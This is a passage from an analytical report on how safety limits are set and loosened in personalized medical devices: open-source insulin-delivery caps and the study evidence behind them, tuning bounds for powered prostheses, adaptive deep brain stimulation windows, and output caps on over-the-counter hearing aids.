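The adult in the opening case, who needs 4 units of basal insulin an hour, would be well within the limit. AndroidAPS suggests a maximum of 4 times the highest programmed rate, which would be 16 for this person, so the cap of 10 or 12 would apply instead. The categories are broad, though. A woman early in pregnancy may need no more insulin than before, but her cap rises to 25. Users also choose the category themselves, so a parent who finds the cap of 2 units an hour too low for a child could select "teenager" and raise it to 5.

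AndroidAPS also unlocks its features in stages, called objectives. Until the end of objective 5, the software only suggests changes. The user has to approve each one, and a suggestion expires after about 9 minutes. At objective 6, the software can cut insulin to prevent low blood sugar. Fully automatic dosing comes at objective 7 and microboluses at objective 9.

This order gives users time to find errors in their settings while the software can still do little harm. It checks that they understand the system but doesn't measure how much insulin they tolerate, and finishing the objectives doesn't raise any of the caps.

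A single microbolus cannot exceed half the insulin currently needed, the room left under the maximum for active insulin, or the amount the basal rate would deliver in a set time, 30 minutes by default. For a user with a basal rate of 0.6 units an hour, the default time makes the third limit 0.3 units. AndroidAPS recommends raising the set time in 15-minute steps, watching the effect over several meals after each step, and stopping at 90 minutes.

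Doses of 0.3 units every five minutes add up to 3.6 units an hour, more than the same user's basal cap of 2.4. At the 90-minute setting, the total could reach 10.8 units an hour. The basal cap no longer prevents this, though the other two limits would usually stop delivery well before that point. A user who turns on microboluses should therefore pay most attention to the maximum for active insulin.

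The limits have also loosened over time. OpenAPS confined microboluses to the hours after a meal, while AndroidAPS has a setting that allows them at any hour. That setting works only with sensors that AndroidAPS classifies as reliable. It excludes the first FreeStyle Libre, because a failing sensor might repeat old readings indefinitely.

The developers keep their most experimental feature, Auto ISF, out of the ordinary release. It strengthens or weakens the correction factor according to glucose patterns, and it can raise the usual size limit on a microbolus up to fivefold. To use it, a user has to install a development version and turn on an engineering mode, since finishing the objectives does not unlock it. The default values change nothing until the user raises them.

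### Limits that hold by convention

All these limits are in code that users can edit. AndroidAPS calls its caps hard limits, and users can't exceed them through the menus, but they could change a 10 to a 20 in the source code and rebuild the app. Such editing is not unusual. DiSimone (2019), in *Tidepool Loop v1.0*, counts nine common code changes that Loop's documentation offered its users.

The caps are therefore a convention. They are in the standard code, the instructions recommend them, and removing them takes some work. That work deters people who would change a limit on impulse, but having the patience and technical skill to do it is not evidence that a person can tolerate more insulin.

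### The Loop study

Lum and colleagues followed 558 people aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using Loop. Participants learned of the study online or when they ordered the radio device, and they set up the app themselves, without guidance from the researchers. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, a gain of about 95 minutes a day. At night, it rose from 66% to 76%. Time below 54 mg/dL, already low, fell slightly.

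The study had no control group, but the researchers compared people with their own earlier readings, and the improvement appeared on the first day. A gradual increase in effort or skill would not produce such an immediate change, so this is good evidence that the software helped these people.

The figures for severe hypoglycemia, meaning blood sugar so low that people cannot treat themselves, are harder to interpret. There were 18.7 such events per 100 person-years on Loop, compared with a rate of 181 in the three months before. Participants reported the later events in response to weekly prompts, and researchers confirmed them from a description, but the earlier figure relied only on participants' memories. People may also have started using Loop after an unusually bad few months, in which case they would probably have improved anyway.

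The share of people who had severe lows gives a steadier comparison. It was 18% in the three months before Loop and 5% in the first three months on it. A US registry of people with type 1 diabetes had found 6% over the same length of time, according to the clearance documents for Tidepool Loop, which Innolitics republishes. People on Loop were therefore about as likely to have a severe low as others with type 1 diabetes, and their share before Loop was unusually high. Loop may well have reduced severe lows, but a tenfold reduction is not believable.

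The participants were also far from typical. Among those who gave the information, 70% had a household income of at least $100,000, and 85% had a university degree or, for children, a parent with one. Their average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over about three months, was already 6.8%, within the usual goal of below 7%. The study left out another 241 people who had enrolled, nearly all because they sent too little data, and 62 of the 558 participants later stopped sending it for unknown reasons. If some of them gave up because Loop worked badly, the results are too favourable.

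The 33 participants with household incomes under $50,000 seemed to benefit as much as the rest, which is mildly reassuring evidence that the benefit does not depend on income. But they had also chosen to build their own system, so the study cannot be used to predict how Loop would work for someone who was given it without asking.

### CREATE and the weaker studies

Randomization partly solves this problem because motivated people end up in both groups. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) summarizes the CREATE trial, which randomly assigned 97 adults and children to an open-source system or to a pump with a glucose sensor but no comparable automation. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% with the ordinary pump. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage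 points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day. Adults and children benefited about equally.

This trial is the best evidence that an open-source algorithm works. It is weaker evidence about building one's own system, because participants used a modified version of AndroidAPS with a pump that was not yet on sale. The trial also didn't compare open-source software with a commercial automated system.

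Nobody in CREATE had a severe low, but only 44 people used the open-source system, for 24 weeks. That is about 20 person-years, so the true rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 person-years, not far below the rate in the Loop study.

Before CREATE, the evidence was much weaker. Morrison, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use*, found 17 cohort studies up to the end of 2021 and no randomized trials. Six of the cohort studies named possible confounders, but none of the six adjusted for them.

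Two studies of these systems gave very different results. In an online survey of 209 users, self-reported time in range rose from 64% to 81%. At a ski camp for 22 children, where clinicians collected the data, time in range was 82% both with AndroidAPS and with a conventional pump and sensor. Three supervised days are a poor test of a system whose main benefit may come at home, and these children had little room to improve. Still, the larger gain comes from users' own reports, and they had more reason than the clinicians to report one.

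The published case reports on pregnancy have a similar weakness, because doctors are more likely to write up a pregnancy that went well. In most of the nine pregnancies with detailed figures, women kept glucose in the pregnancy range more than 70% of the time in every trimester. In CIRCUIT, the trial of Control-IQ, the average was 65.4%, but that figure includes every woman enrolled.

A survey from Brazil gives more reason for caution. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life*, recruited 62 AndroidAPS users through social media and compared them with 309 people who did not use automated delivery. The AndroidAPS users reported fewer severe lows (0.5 a year against 1.6) and a fall in HbA1c from 7.3% to 6.5%. But 76% of the adults among them had completed higher education, compared with 50% of adults in the other group, and the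 analysis did not adjust for this difference.

Sensor data from 39 of the users showed a problem that self-reports alone would have missed. These users averaged 77.9% of the time in range, but they spent 1.7% of the time below 54 mg/dL, or about 24 minutes a day. The recommended maximum is 1%, and Ventura and colleagues cite 0.5% to 0.6% for the MiniMed 780G. They suggest differences in sensors, the lack of formal training and the algorithm as possible causes. The users had an inexpensive first-generation sensor with an add-on transmitter called MiaoMiao, so some of the lows may have been false readings.

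### The FDA's warning and the replies

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against diabetes devices that it had not authorized, including automated insulin systems. It had received a report that a patient who combined an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorized automated system needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. The agency said that such combinations create risks that nobody has properly evaluated and that patients may not fully understand, and it advised people to use only devices it has reviewed. AJMC reports that before the warning, the agency had left the developers alone because they gave their software away.

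The developers of OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS replied in a joint statement, asking users to report adverse events and rejecting any attempt to play them down. According to RAPS, the OpenAPS developers said the warning was based on one patient outside the United States, who had used a FreeStyle Libre sensor with a MiaoMiao reader and an unspecified version of their algorithm. It was unclear whether the sensor values or the dosing software had caused the overdose.

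Kowalski, president of the type 1 diabetes research charity JDRF, wrote in *JDRF Statement on FDA Safety Warning for DIY Systems* that each person should weigh the risks and benefits from their own perspective, but he also wanted versions that the FDA had reviewed. Three years later, Martin de Bock, who led CREATE, called open-source insulin delivery "a safe and effective technology", AJMC reports. ACP points out that, without approval, patients still depend on clinicians willing to learn about these systems.

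The developers were right that one report cannot show how common overdoses are. But the FDA's argument about untested combinations is still a good one, and CREATE does not refute it, because everyone in that trial used the same well-tested sensor. Every limit in OpenAPS relies on the glucose reading it receives. If that reading is far too high, the caps make the overdose smaller but do not prevent it.

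### How DIY Loop became Tidepool Loop

The FDA was already discussing an authorized version of Loop when it issued the warning. Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software, says it first met the agency about its plans in May 2018 and met it again in June 2019, a month after the warning. Tidepool published the agendas, minutes and safety plans. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023, along with procedures for making some later changes.

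DiSimone's document for the June 2019 meeting describes Tidepool's plan to add limits, and in some cases warnings, to the settings for glucose targets, basal rates, correction factors, carbohydrate ratios and the largest bolus. Users would no longer be able to edit the code. But Tidepool did treat users' changes as evidence about which defaults were wrong, and it adopted two of the nine popular edits for everyone, including one that made the Apple Watch app offer 100% of the recommended bolus instead of 75%.

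Tidepool also planned to remove an older model of insulin action that let users enter a duration as short as 2 hours, because, DiSimone said, such durations "are not real". On the MiniMed 780G, a 2-hour setting was associated with more time in range, which suggests that entering a false duration can be an indirect way to get more insulin, much like entering fake carbs.

The cleared version has an outer range that users cannot leave and a narrower one outside which they get a warning:

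| Setting (mg/dL) | Permitted range | Range without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | 87 to 180 | 100 to 115 |
| Level at which insulin stops | 67 to 110 | 74 to 80 |

A clinician prescribes the starting values. After that, a user can set a target of 90 by confirming a warning, even with no record of how they did at 100. The limits are based on evidence about groups of people.

### What 175 people can establish

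Tidepool relied on the Loop study instead of running a new clinical trial of its finished app. The study included 872 people, 606 new to Loop and 266 already using it. Many had used settings that Tidepool Loop would not allow, so one analysis covered only the 175 people (20%) who fitted the product's intended use. They were at least 6 years old, used one of two approved insulins, and kept their settings within the new limits at least 90% of the time.

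| | All new users | The 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range before Loop | 67% | 62% |
| Time in range on Loop | 74% | 70% |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years on Loop | 22.6 | 42.3 |

The 175 people spent 8 percentage points more of their time in range, and their time below 54 mg/dL did not change. This is reasonable evidence that people can do well with settings inside the limits, which is what a regulator needs to know about a product that enforces those limits.

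The last row is weak evidence that people who stayed within the limits were less safe. The rate for the 175 comes from only 23 events in 14 people. Allowing for repeated events in the same person, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65. The figure for all new users also covers twelve months instead of six, and severe lows were more frequent early on. More than half of the 23 events happened to the 26 people who had had a severe low in the three months before Loop. Past lows predict future ones, and a few such people can strongly affect the rate in a group this small.

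The analysis cannot show that the limits protected anyone. People chose their own settings, and those who stayed inside the limits may have differed from the others in many ways. Selection also depended on what people did during the study, so someone who started inside the limits, had trouble and then moved outside them for more than a tenth of the time would have been excluded, and their trouble would not have been counted. Results from people who chose to keep a target of 100 are also a poor guide to how someone who wants 80 would do if the system didn't allow it.

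It also cannot show that looser settings are dangerous. The 266 existing users, who were free to choose any settings, spent 78% to 79% of the time in range and had 14.2 severe lows per 100 person-years. Their results overstate how well Loop works, since people who had done badly with it had probably stopped using it before the study began. To find out what the limits do, researchers would have to assign some people to use Loop with them and otherwise similar people to use it without them.

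The same evidence has since supported another product, DEKA Loop, which runs on a pump instead of an iPhone. The FDA cleared it based on its similarity to Tidepool Loop.

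## Powered prostheses: tuning to the wearer within set bounds

Someone walking on a powered leg feels a new setting within a step or two, while an insulin user may wait hours to find out that a setting was wrong. Tuning a leg can therefore go much faster, but a bad setting can cause a fall just as quickly. Engineers and prosthetists tune these legs within bounds that they mostly chose by judgement or took from the gait of people without amputations.

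### From stiffness to torque

While the foot is on the ground, each joint follows the spring-and-damper rule given earlier, known as the impedance law:

τ = −K(θ − θₑ) − Bω

Here K is the stiffness, θₑ the resting or equilibrium angle, B the damping, and θ and ω the joint's angle and speed.

Suppose the heel has just landed, and the knee is bent 15° and still bending at 60° a second. Let K be 3 newton-metres per degree, θₑ 5°, and B 0.05 newton-metres for each degree per second. The spring contributes −3 × (15 − 5) = −30 newton-metres and the damper −0.05 × 60 = −3, so the torque is −33 newton-metres. The minus sign means the motor pushes to straighten the knee. With 25% more stiffness, the torque would be −40.5 newton-metres, and the knee would feel firmer under the wearer's weight. With θₑ at 15°, the spring would contribute nothing, and the knee would buckle because only the damper's 3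 newton-metres would resist the bending.

The damping coefficient B should not be negative for any wearer, because a negative value would make the motor push in the direction the joint is already moving, and the movement could grow instead of dying down. Most other bounds depend on the wearer.

Many controllers divide the stride into phases and give each phase its own K, θₑ and B. With four phases, a knee has 12 parameters for level ground. Adding an ankle doubles that to 24, and covering five activities, such as level walking, ramps and stairs, brings it to 120. *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026) cites a knee-ankle leg with 140 parameters. Even with a structured starting point, 24 of them needed adjusting for each wearer, which took up to five hours.

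Trying every combination of three values for each of the 12 knee parameters would take more than 500,000 trials. The parameters also interact. In the example above, doubling K and moving θₑ to 10° leaves the spring's contribution at −30.

### A few clinical settings in place of many parameters

Reznick and colleagues built a tuning interface that replaces these parameters with a few settings like those on ordinary prosthetic knees. Each setting is an offset from the able-bodied value.

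| Setting | Permitted range | One wearer's final setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knee stiffness at heel strike | −50% to +60% | +25% |
| Knee flexion during swing | −10° to +30° | No change |
| Ankle push-off torque | −50% to +60% | +50% |

The prosthetist can also change how much the knee helps with standing up and sitting down. The software turns the settings into new curves for K, θₑ and B, and also applies the changes made on level ground to slopes.

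Reznick and colleagues tested the interface with one 27-year-old man, who was already familiar with the leg, and his own prosthetist. The man tried a high and a low preset for each setting, then compared pairs of settings until both men were satisfied with his gait. The reported time is under 20 minutes and the listed rounds add up to about 21, both far less than five hours. There were eight rounds of about 2 minutes for walking and five of 1 minute for sitting and standing.

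The prosthesis wearer's push-off setting ended close to its upper bound, so the next wearer might well want more push-off than the range allows. Wearers of the XoNav hip exoskeleton never came near their cap.

However, the bound applies to the setting, and the leg's movement did not match the setting exactly. When push-off was set to +50%, peak ankle torque rose by only 20% to 29%, depending on the slope. The extra push-off also had the unintended effect of making the knee bend further during swing on slopes. Limiting each setting therefore only loosely controls what the leg does.

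### What would justify the bounds

Reznick and colleagues set the limits of each range by judgement. To justify the +60% limit on push-off, they would first need to say what harm it prevents. While tuning, they found that too much push-off could destabilize the wearer, so the obvious outcome to measure is how often wearers stumble or nearly stumble.

Researchers would then have to test settings up to the bound and somewhat beyond it, with the wearer in a harness. The tests would need people of different weights and strengths, and should include slopes, sudden stops and fatigue. They should also cover combinations of settings, since +60% push-off may be safe alone but unsafe with 30° of extra knee flexion. A test of one man walking for 30 seconds on each of three slopes provides almost none of this evidence. Without an estimate of where harm begins, nobody knows how large the safety margin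 is, and the bound could be too tight or too loose.

Scaling the push-off limit to body weight also needs a defence. The top of the range corresponds to a peak torque of 1.6 newton-metres per kilogram, or about 186 newton-metres for this 116 kg wearer and 96 for someone who weighs 60 kg. This scaling assumes that heavier people can control proportionally more push-off, which is doubtful for someone who is both heavy and weak.

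### How software learns to tune a knee

Reinforcement learning is a method in which software tries changes, scores the results and gradually improves its rule for choosing the next change. Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, used it to tune all 12 parameters of a powered knee. The process runs as follows:

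1. The wearer takes four strides. The software averages them and finds the peak knee angle in each of the four phases, along with its timing.
2. It subtracts the target values, which gives an error in degrees and an error in timing for each phase.
3. A rule called the *policy* turns those errors into small changes in K, θₑ and B.
4. After four more strides, the software scores the result by adding up the squared errors that remain and a small charge for the size of the change.
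5. After 15 such samples, it estimates the total future cost of each possible change and rewrites the policy to choose the cheapest.

Tuning ends when every peak is within 1.5° of its target and every timing within 3%, in at least eight of ten consecutive updates. This took 28 to 43 updates when the software started from a policy trained on the same wearer's earlier data, and 53 to 126 when it started from a random policy.

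The constraint in Li and colleagues' "policy iteration with constraint embedded" applies to the cost estimate in step 5, not to the wearer's safety. Every cost is a sum of squares, so the true total can never be negative, but an estimate based on few samples can be. Take a single error x and a single change u, and suppose the software estimates the cost as x² + 4xu + u². For an error of 1 and a change of −1, the estimate is −2, and the software would favor that change because its estimated cost is lower than any true cost could be. The method replaces the estimate with the nearest one that never goes below zero, in this case 1.5(x + u)², which gives zero for the same change. This helps the software learn from little data.

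To protect the wearer, a separate rule makes the software restore the starting settings if a peak angle is more than 12° from its target. An experimenter has already checked those settings by watching the wearer walk or asking how it feels. Li and colleagues chose 12° because it covers two standard deviations of the variation in normal walking.

That figure describes how much people without amputations differ from one another and does not predict when a prosthesis user is likely to fall. It is also the same in both directions, although a knee that bends 12° too little during swing is more likely to make the toe catch the ground than one that bends 12° too much. The rule responds only after the knee has left the range, whereas safe Bayesian optimization is designed to avoid trying unsafe settings.

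Wearers needed this reset rule. In one trial, a man with an above-knee amputation started with a policy learned on a man without an amputation. In one phase of his stride, the errors grew until they triggered a reset, then grew again. He reached the target after 72 updates, or about 9 minutes of walking.

### A test on a commercial knee

Liu and colleagues tested the same method on the Power Knee, a commercial prosthesis made by Össur. The software could change only the four settings that prosthetists already use, each within the range the knee accepts and by at most 15% of that range at a time. It had no access to the knee's own controller, and it could not widen the ranges, whatever the results.

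The researchers trained a policy on 150 tuning steps from one man without an amputation, walking on a treadmill. They tested it on three other men without amputations, who wore the knee on an adapter and walked along a 5-metre walkway in a safety harness. One of them repeated the test with a second target. The policy reached its goal in all four trials, within 8 to 18 tuning steps, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. Averaged over the trials, the errors in the four knee angles fell by 64% to 90%.

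This is good evidence that tuning can be fast in a clinic-sized space. In three of the four trials, though, the software finished before its first scheduled policy update, so it found each person's settings with a rule learned entirely from somebody else. That may work less well for people with amputations, who differ in how they control the remaining limb and how the socket fits.

The evidence on safety is much thinner. Nobody fell, but the four trials included only about 264 strides of tuning in total. By the 3/n rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one fall every 88 strides. One participant stumbled early in both of his trials. Liu and colleagues treat the quick recovery as a sign that the software is robust, which is fair with respect to the tuning. But the scoring counts a stumble only as a brief error in knee angle, even though for the wearer it is close to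 the event that a limit should prevent.

### Moving the trial and error off the wearer

*A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (Le, Posh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of tuning a powered knee and ankle together for three people with above-knee amputations. In the first, the software learned directly while each person walked. For two of the three, the prosthesis's scores got worse over the session, and one of those sessions ended early because of discomfort.

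In the second, the researchers recorded three minutes of each person's walking. A simulator replayed the hip movements and, with small corrections, the ground forces, while software tried thousands of settings for the simulated knee and ankle. The search took 16 to 29 hours of computing and required no effort from the wearer. The best settings improved scores on the real leg by 42% to 59% over the untuned controller.

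Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.96 or higher for each person. However, the 25 controllers tested on each person included some deliberately poor ones, and a wide spread of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. A more useful finding is that, for every wearer, the controller that did best on the real leg was among the simulator's top five. A clinic could therefore test only those five on the patient.

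The simulator assumes that people move their hips in much the same way whatever the knee and ankle do. Le and colleagues tested this assumption on level ground at 0.8 metres a second, and it held reasonably well. It would not hold in a stumble, when the wearer moves the hip differently to recover. The simulator is therefore useful for ruling out settings that produce a poor gait, but not for finding out which settings make falls more likely.

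### A population assumption in the goal

The software tunes the leg's settings to the wearer, but it usually scores them by how closely the leg reproduces the gait of able-bodied people, a population that does not include the wearer.

Le and colleagues defend the able-bodied target as a benchmark, not as the ideal gait for a prosthesis user. Copying the wearer's other leg would need extra sensors, and they cite evidence that more normal movement in the prosthesis can reduce strain on the remaining joints. These are reasonable grounds for a first target. Li and colleagues concede that the target may not match what the user prefers, or what is best for balance, symmetry or energy use. Their system also measures its 12° limit from that target, so a wearer whose steadiest gait was 15° away from it in one phase would trigger a reset every time they reached that gait.

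In *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, Fylstra, Lee and colleagues (2022) tuned the 12 knee parameters toward normal knee motion for seven people without amputations and four with. Each participant went through the tuning once without feedback, and again while a screen showed how long they stood on the prosthesis with each step.

The researchers also measured the *margin of stability*, the sideways distance between the foot and a point that combines the body's position with its speed. Speed matters because a body moving sideways keeps going. For someone with a 0.9-metre leg, a sideways speed of 0.1 metres a second shifts the point by about 3.5 cm.

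The margin did not change on average, but for one man with an amputation it was 23% smaller after tuning with the screen, and tuning took about 20 more updates. This result comes from one person, and the effort of following the screen may have unsettled his gait. Still, his knee reached its target both times, so software that scored only knee motion would have counted both results as successes.

The benefit of personal tuning is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues note that methods that search for a single best group of settings have made walking with exoskeletons less tiring but have not outperformed generic settings for prosthesis users. If a setting outside the range would help a wearer only slightly, refusing it does little harm, and loosening the bound requires stronger evidence.

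### What wearers notice and prefer

An alternative is to let the wearer choose the goal, which requires people to feel the difference between settings. Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*. They gave eight people with below-knee amputations a prosthetic ankle whose stiffness could change between steps. Each person compared 72 pairs of settings and said whether the second was stiffer. On average, the participants could detect a 7.7% change with 75% accuracy, and the most sensitive person could detect 3.7%. The stiffness they preferred, adjusted for body weight, varied nearly threefold between people.

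Prosthetists watching someone walk can prefer a different ankle stiffness from the one the wearer prefers by feel. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020), seven people with amputations walked at 13 levels of stiffness in random order while prosthetists watched. After each walk, the wearers and prosthetists silently indicated whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer. On average, the prosthetists preferred an ankle 26% stiffer than the wearers did.

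The wearers were also more consistent, with choices that varied by 5.6% around their own preferred level, compared with 23% for the prosthetists. One prosthetist largely deferred to the patient because the changes were too small to see.

The wearers' consistency counts in their favour, but they could be consistently wrong, and Shepherd and Rouse had no independent measure of the best stiffness. They suggest that prosthetists may choose stiffer ankles because the faults of a soft one, such as the foot slapping down, may be easier to see, or that prosthetists may deliberately err toward stiffness because they consider too soft worse than too stiff. When wearers and prosthetists discussed the setting, neither side's preference consistently won. One wearer with very steady preferences moved toward the prosthetist's choice, trusting that the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term.

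In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) investigated what wearers' preferences reflect. Seven people with below-knee amputations used an unmarked dial to choose the stiffness they preferred. The researchers then measured their walking at that stiffness and at levels 15% and 30% above and below it. Of 25 measures of movement and force, only the similarity between the prosthetic ankle's motion and the other ankle's was best near the preferred stiffness. The energy used in walking hardly changed with stiffness.

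Heavier people also did not prefer stiffer ankles, although manufacturers base their stiffness tables partly on weight. Seven people are too few to rule out a link, and weight may still matter for how much load a foot can bear. But a table based on weight looks like a poor guide to what a particular person will prefer.

Participants also walked more slowly when the ankle was softer than they preferred, but not when it was stiffer. If that holds more widely, the prosthetists' habit of choosing a stiffer ankle may slow wearers only a little, and choosing one that is too soft may slow them more.

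### Preference as a guide to safety

Wearers' preferences would keep them safe only if they disliked the settings that make them fall. There is some reason to expect that they do. In Reznick and colleagues' session, the push-off setting was raised to stop a sensation of falling into the next stride. In Le and colleagues' study, the leg's scores were getting worse in the session that ended because of discomfort.

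The reasons for doubt are stronger. The wearer in Reznick and colleagues' study later compared the two walking controllers without knowing which was which, and he preferred the untuned one. The researchers attributed this to his long experience with it and too little time on the new settings. If they are right, a wearer's preference in a 20-minute session can depend on what they are used to. Shepherd and Rouse note that people adapt to a new prosthetic foot over several weeks, so a preference may not last.

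The preference studies also provide little evidence about falls. Clites and colleagues' 25 main measures did not include falls, stumbles or margins of stability. Their participants walked on level surfaces in a laboratory, whereas many falls begin with a trip or uneven pavement. A setting can feel comfortable during ordinary walking but leave too little room to recover from an unusual step, and the wearer cannot feel this in advance.

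A better test would have each wearer use two settings at home for several weeks each, without being told which was which, and would record every stumble and fall. Falls are too rare to be a useful measure, but stumbles are common enough to stand in for them, provided that the settings that increase stumbles also increase falls. Until such tests are done, discomfort is a good reason to stop a trial. Comfort is a reasonable way to choose among settings already known to be safe, but a weak argument for going beyond them.

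### When the conditions change

Preferences can also depend on what the wearer is doing. In Clites and colleagues' study, six of the seven people preferred a softer ankle at their usual speed than at faster or slower ones. A setting chosen in one condition may be wrong for another, but asking about every setting in every condition would exhaust the wearer.

Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, tried to reduce the number of questions by modeling preferences as changing gradually, so that an answer given at one walking speed counts as partial evidence about nearby speeds. They used data from nine healthy adults who wore ankle or elbow exoskeletons, rated settings as acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable, and compared settings in pairs.

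With only five settings tried in each condition, the model's estimate of a person's ankle preferences correlated at 0.72 with the estimate from all of that person's data. Treating each condition separately gave 0.64. For the elbow, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.48. The gains are modest and come from reanalysing existing data, so nobody has yet shown that wearers end up with better settings.

Assuming that preferences change gradually between conditions can also do harm. In simulations where they differed sharply, sharing answers across conditions made the model worse than learning each condition separately. The same could happen when prosthesis software carries settings from level ground over to a ramp. A wrong guess about comfort means a few unpleasant steps. To use the same shortcut for a safety bound, engineers would need evidence that the risk of falling also changes gradually between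 conditions, which a wearer's comfort ratings cannot provide.

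## Who may loosen a limit: patients, clinicians, carers and manufacturers

Even when there is good evidence that a person tolerates a looser setting, who may loosen the limit depends on the device. With some devices a clinician decides, and with some the user does. With others, nobody can change the limit for one person once the device is on sale.

### A window that the clinician chooses

In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the manufacturer fixes the range of stimulation strengths that the implant can deliver. Within that range, the clinician sets a narrower window for each patient, and patients with a handheld controller can adjust the strength inside that window. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians set the window to run from the strength at which symptoms improve to the strength at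 which side effects begin. The upper limit therefore depends on the patient's response, but only the clinician can change it.

In adaptive stimulation, software chooses the strength within the window. The implant records beta waves, brain rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tend to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff. In "dual-threshold" mode, the software gradually raises the strength when beta activity is above an upper threshold and reduces it when activity is below a lower one. Clinicians typically set the thresholds 20% in from each end of the patient's recorded range, so if beta activity runs from 10 to 60 units, the thresholds are 20 and 50. The clinician's choices are also limited. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, the clinician can program the "onset duration", which helps prevent false detections,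 only between 1.2 and 2 seconds.

The window also limits the harm from a false signal, which can raise the stimulation strength only to a level that the patient has already tolerated. Heartbeats and movement can contaminate the recording and make the software respond to something other than the disease. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, a study of eight patients, lists such errors among the problems its researchers had to solve.

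Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of its adaptive system on 24 February 2025. Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) reports that 44 of 45 participants in the main trial, ADAPT-PD, chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. But Koeglsperger and colleagues note that 68 people enrolled, which means the 44 are 65% of those who enrolled. About a third dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor.

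Compared with continuous stimulation, dual-threshold mode gave participants an average of about 1.4 more hours a day of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements, but 13 of 35 had fewer such hours. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, and the researchers revised their main measure of success after the fact.

### Prescribing outside the label

A device's label describes the uses and users that the regulator has reviewed. In the United States, a clinician may prescribe a legally marketed device for a use outside its label, but the manufacturer generally may not promote that use. Marks and colleagues discuss one such use, U200 insulin in automated pumps, which the FDA has not approved.

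A clinician who prescribes U200 insulin off-label cannot change the limits built into the pump's software. But the prescription in effect doubles the limits set in units, so the clinician takes on the job of checking every programmed dose.

Labels can also exclude people by dose. *Open-source automated insulin delivery* (Braune, Lal and colleagues, 2021) lists a European system, the Diabeloop DBLG1, that was approved at the time only for people who used less than 90 units of insulin a day. Prescribing it for someone who uses 95 units would be off-label, as it would for someone who uses 180. Results from people just under the limit are a fair guide to how the system would work at 95 units but a poor one at 180, so clinicians can infer little about the size of the risk from the fact that a use is off-label.

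### A cap with no clinician involved

Since October 2022, American adults who believe they have mild to moderate hearing loss have been able to buy hearing aids without a test or a prescription. FDA (2022) rules cap their output at 111 decibels of sound pressure (dB SPL), or 117 while the aid is using input-controlled compression, which reduces amplification as the surroundings get louder. No clinician can raise the cap on these aids. Someone who needs more output has to get a prescription aid, which a professional selects and adjusts.

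The FDA drew on a US workplace guideline that allows 8 hours a day at 85 decibels, on a scale weighted for human hearing, and halves the time for every extra 3 decibels. A hearing aid running constantly at 120 dB SPL would reach that daily limit in 28 seconds, one at 117 in 56 seconds, and one at 111 in nearly 4 minutes. The FDA had first proposed 120 for aids with compression, but lowered the figure because exposure adds up over a day and because some users have stiff fingers or cognitive difficulties and need longer to turn the sound down. It expects aids to reach their maximum rarely, if at all.

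The main dispute was over *gain*, the number of decibels that an aid adds. With a gain of 30 dB, soft speech at 50 dB comes out at 80 dB, far below the output cap. *Regulatory Recommendations for OTC Hearing Aids* (2018), a paper by four US professional bodies writing as the Hearing Care Associations, proposed a gain limit of 25 dB as well as an output cap. The associations based this limit on a person at the upper end of moderate hearing loss who wears two aids and listens to soft sounds. A standard fitting formula gives this person a gain of 28.7 dB as an experienced user and 22.3 dB as a new one. The associations assumed equal numbers of each, for an average of 25.5 dB.

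A limit of 25 dB would therefore leave that experienced user almost 4 dB short. The figure was also partly a compromise. According to the Academy of Doctors of Audiology (ADA, 2022), every association made concessions to reach a gain limit of 25 dB and an output limit of 110 dB.

The FDA rejected a gain limit because it would leave soft sounds too quiet for some users and restrict how manufacturers design their aids. These are good reasons, but the output cap does not cover everything that a gain limit would. An aid that adds a constant 35 dB to ordinary speech at 65 dB produces 100 dB, which is well below the cap but would use up the day's allowance under the workplace rule in about 48 minutes. With a gain of 25 dB, it would take 8 hours. The workplace rule is only a rough guide for people who already have hearing loss, and many aids add less to louder sounds. But the FDA accepts that people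 can overexpose themselves without feeling discomfort, and a lower output cap does not protect them from sound at levels beneath it.

The FDA also monitors reports of harm after sale, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Such reports are unlikely to reveal slow damage, because users could easily attribute it to age.

### The case for autonomy and the case for protection

People with type 1 diabetes make treatment decisions many times a day. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) argue in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* that helping a skilled person build an automated system is a logical continuation of this. They would support motivated people who personally accept the risk of an unapproved system, and warn that patients may see an overcautious clinician as paternalistic.

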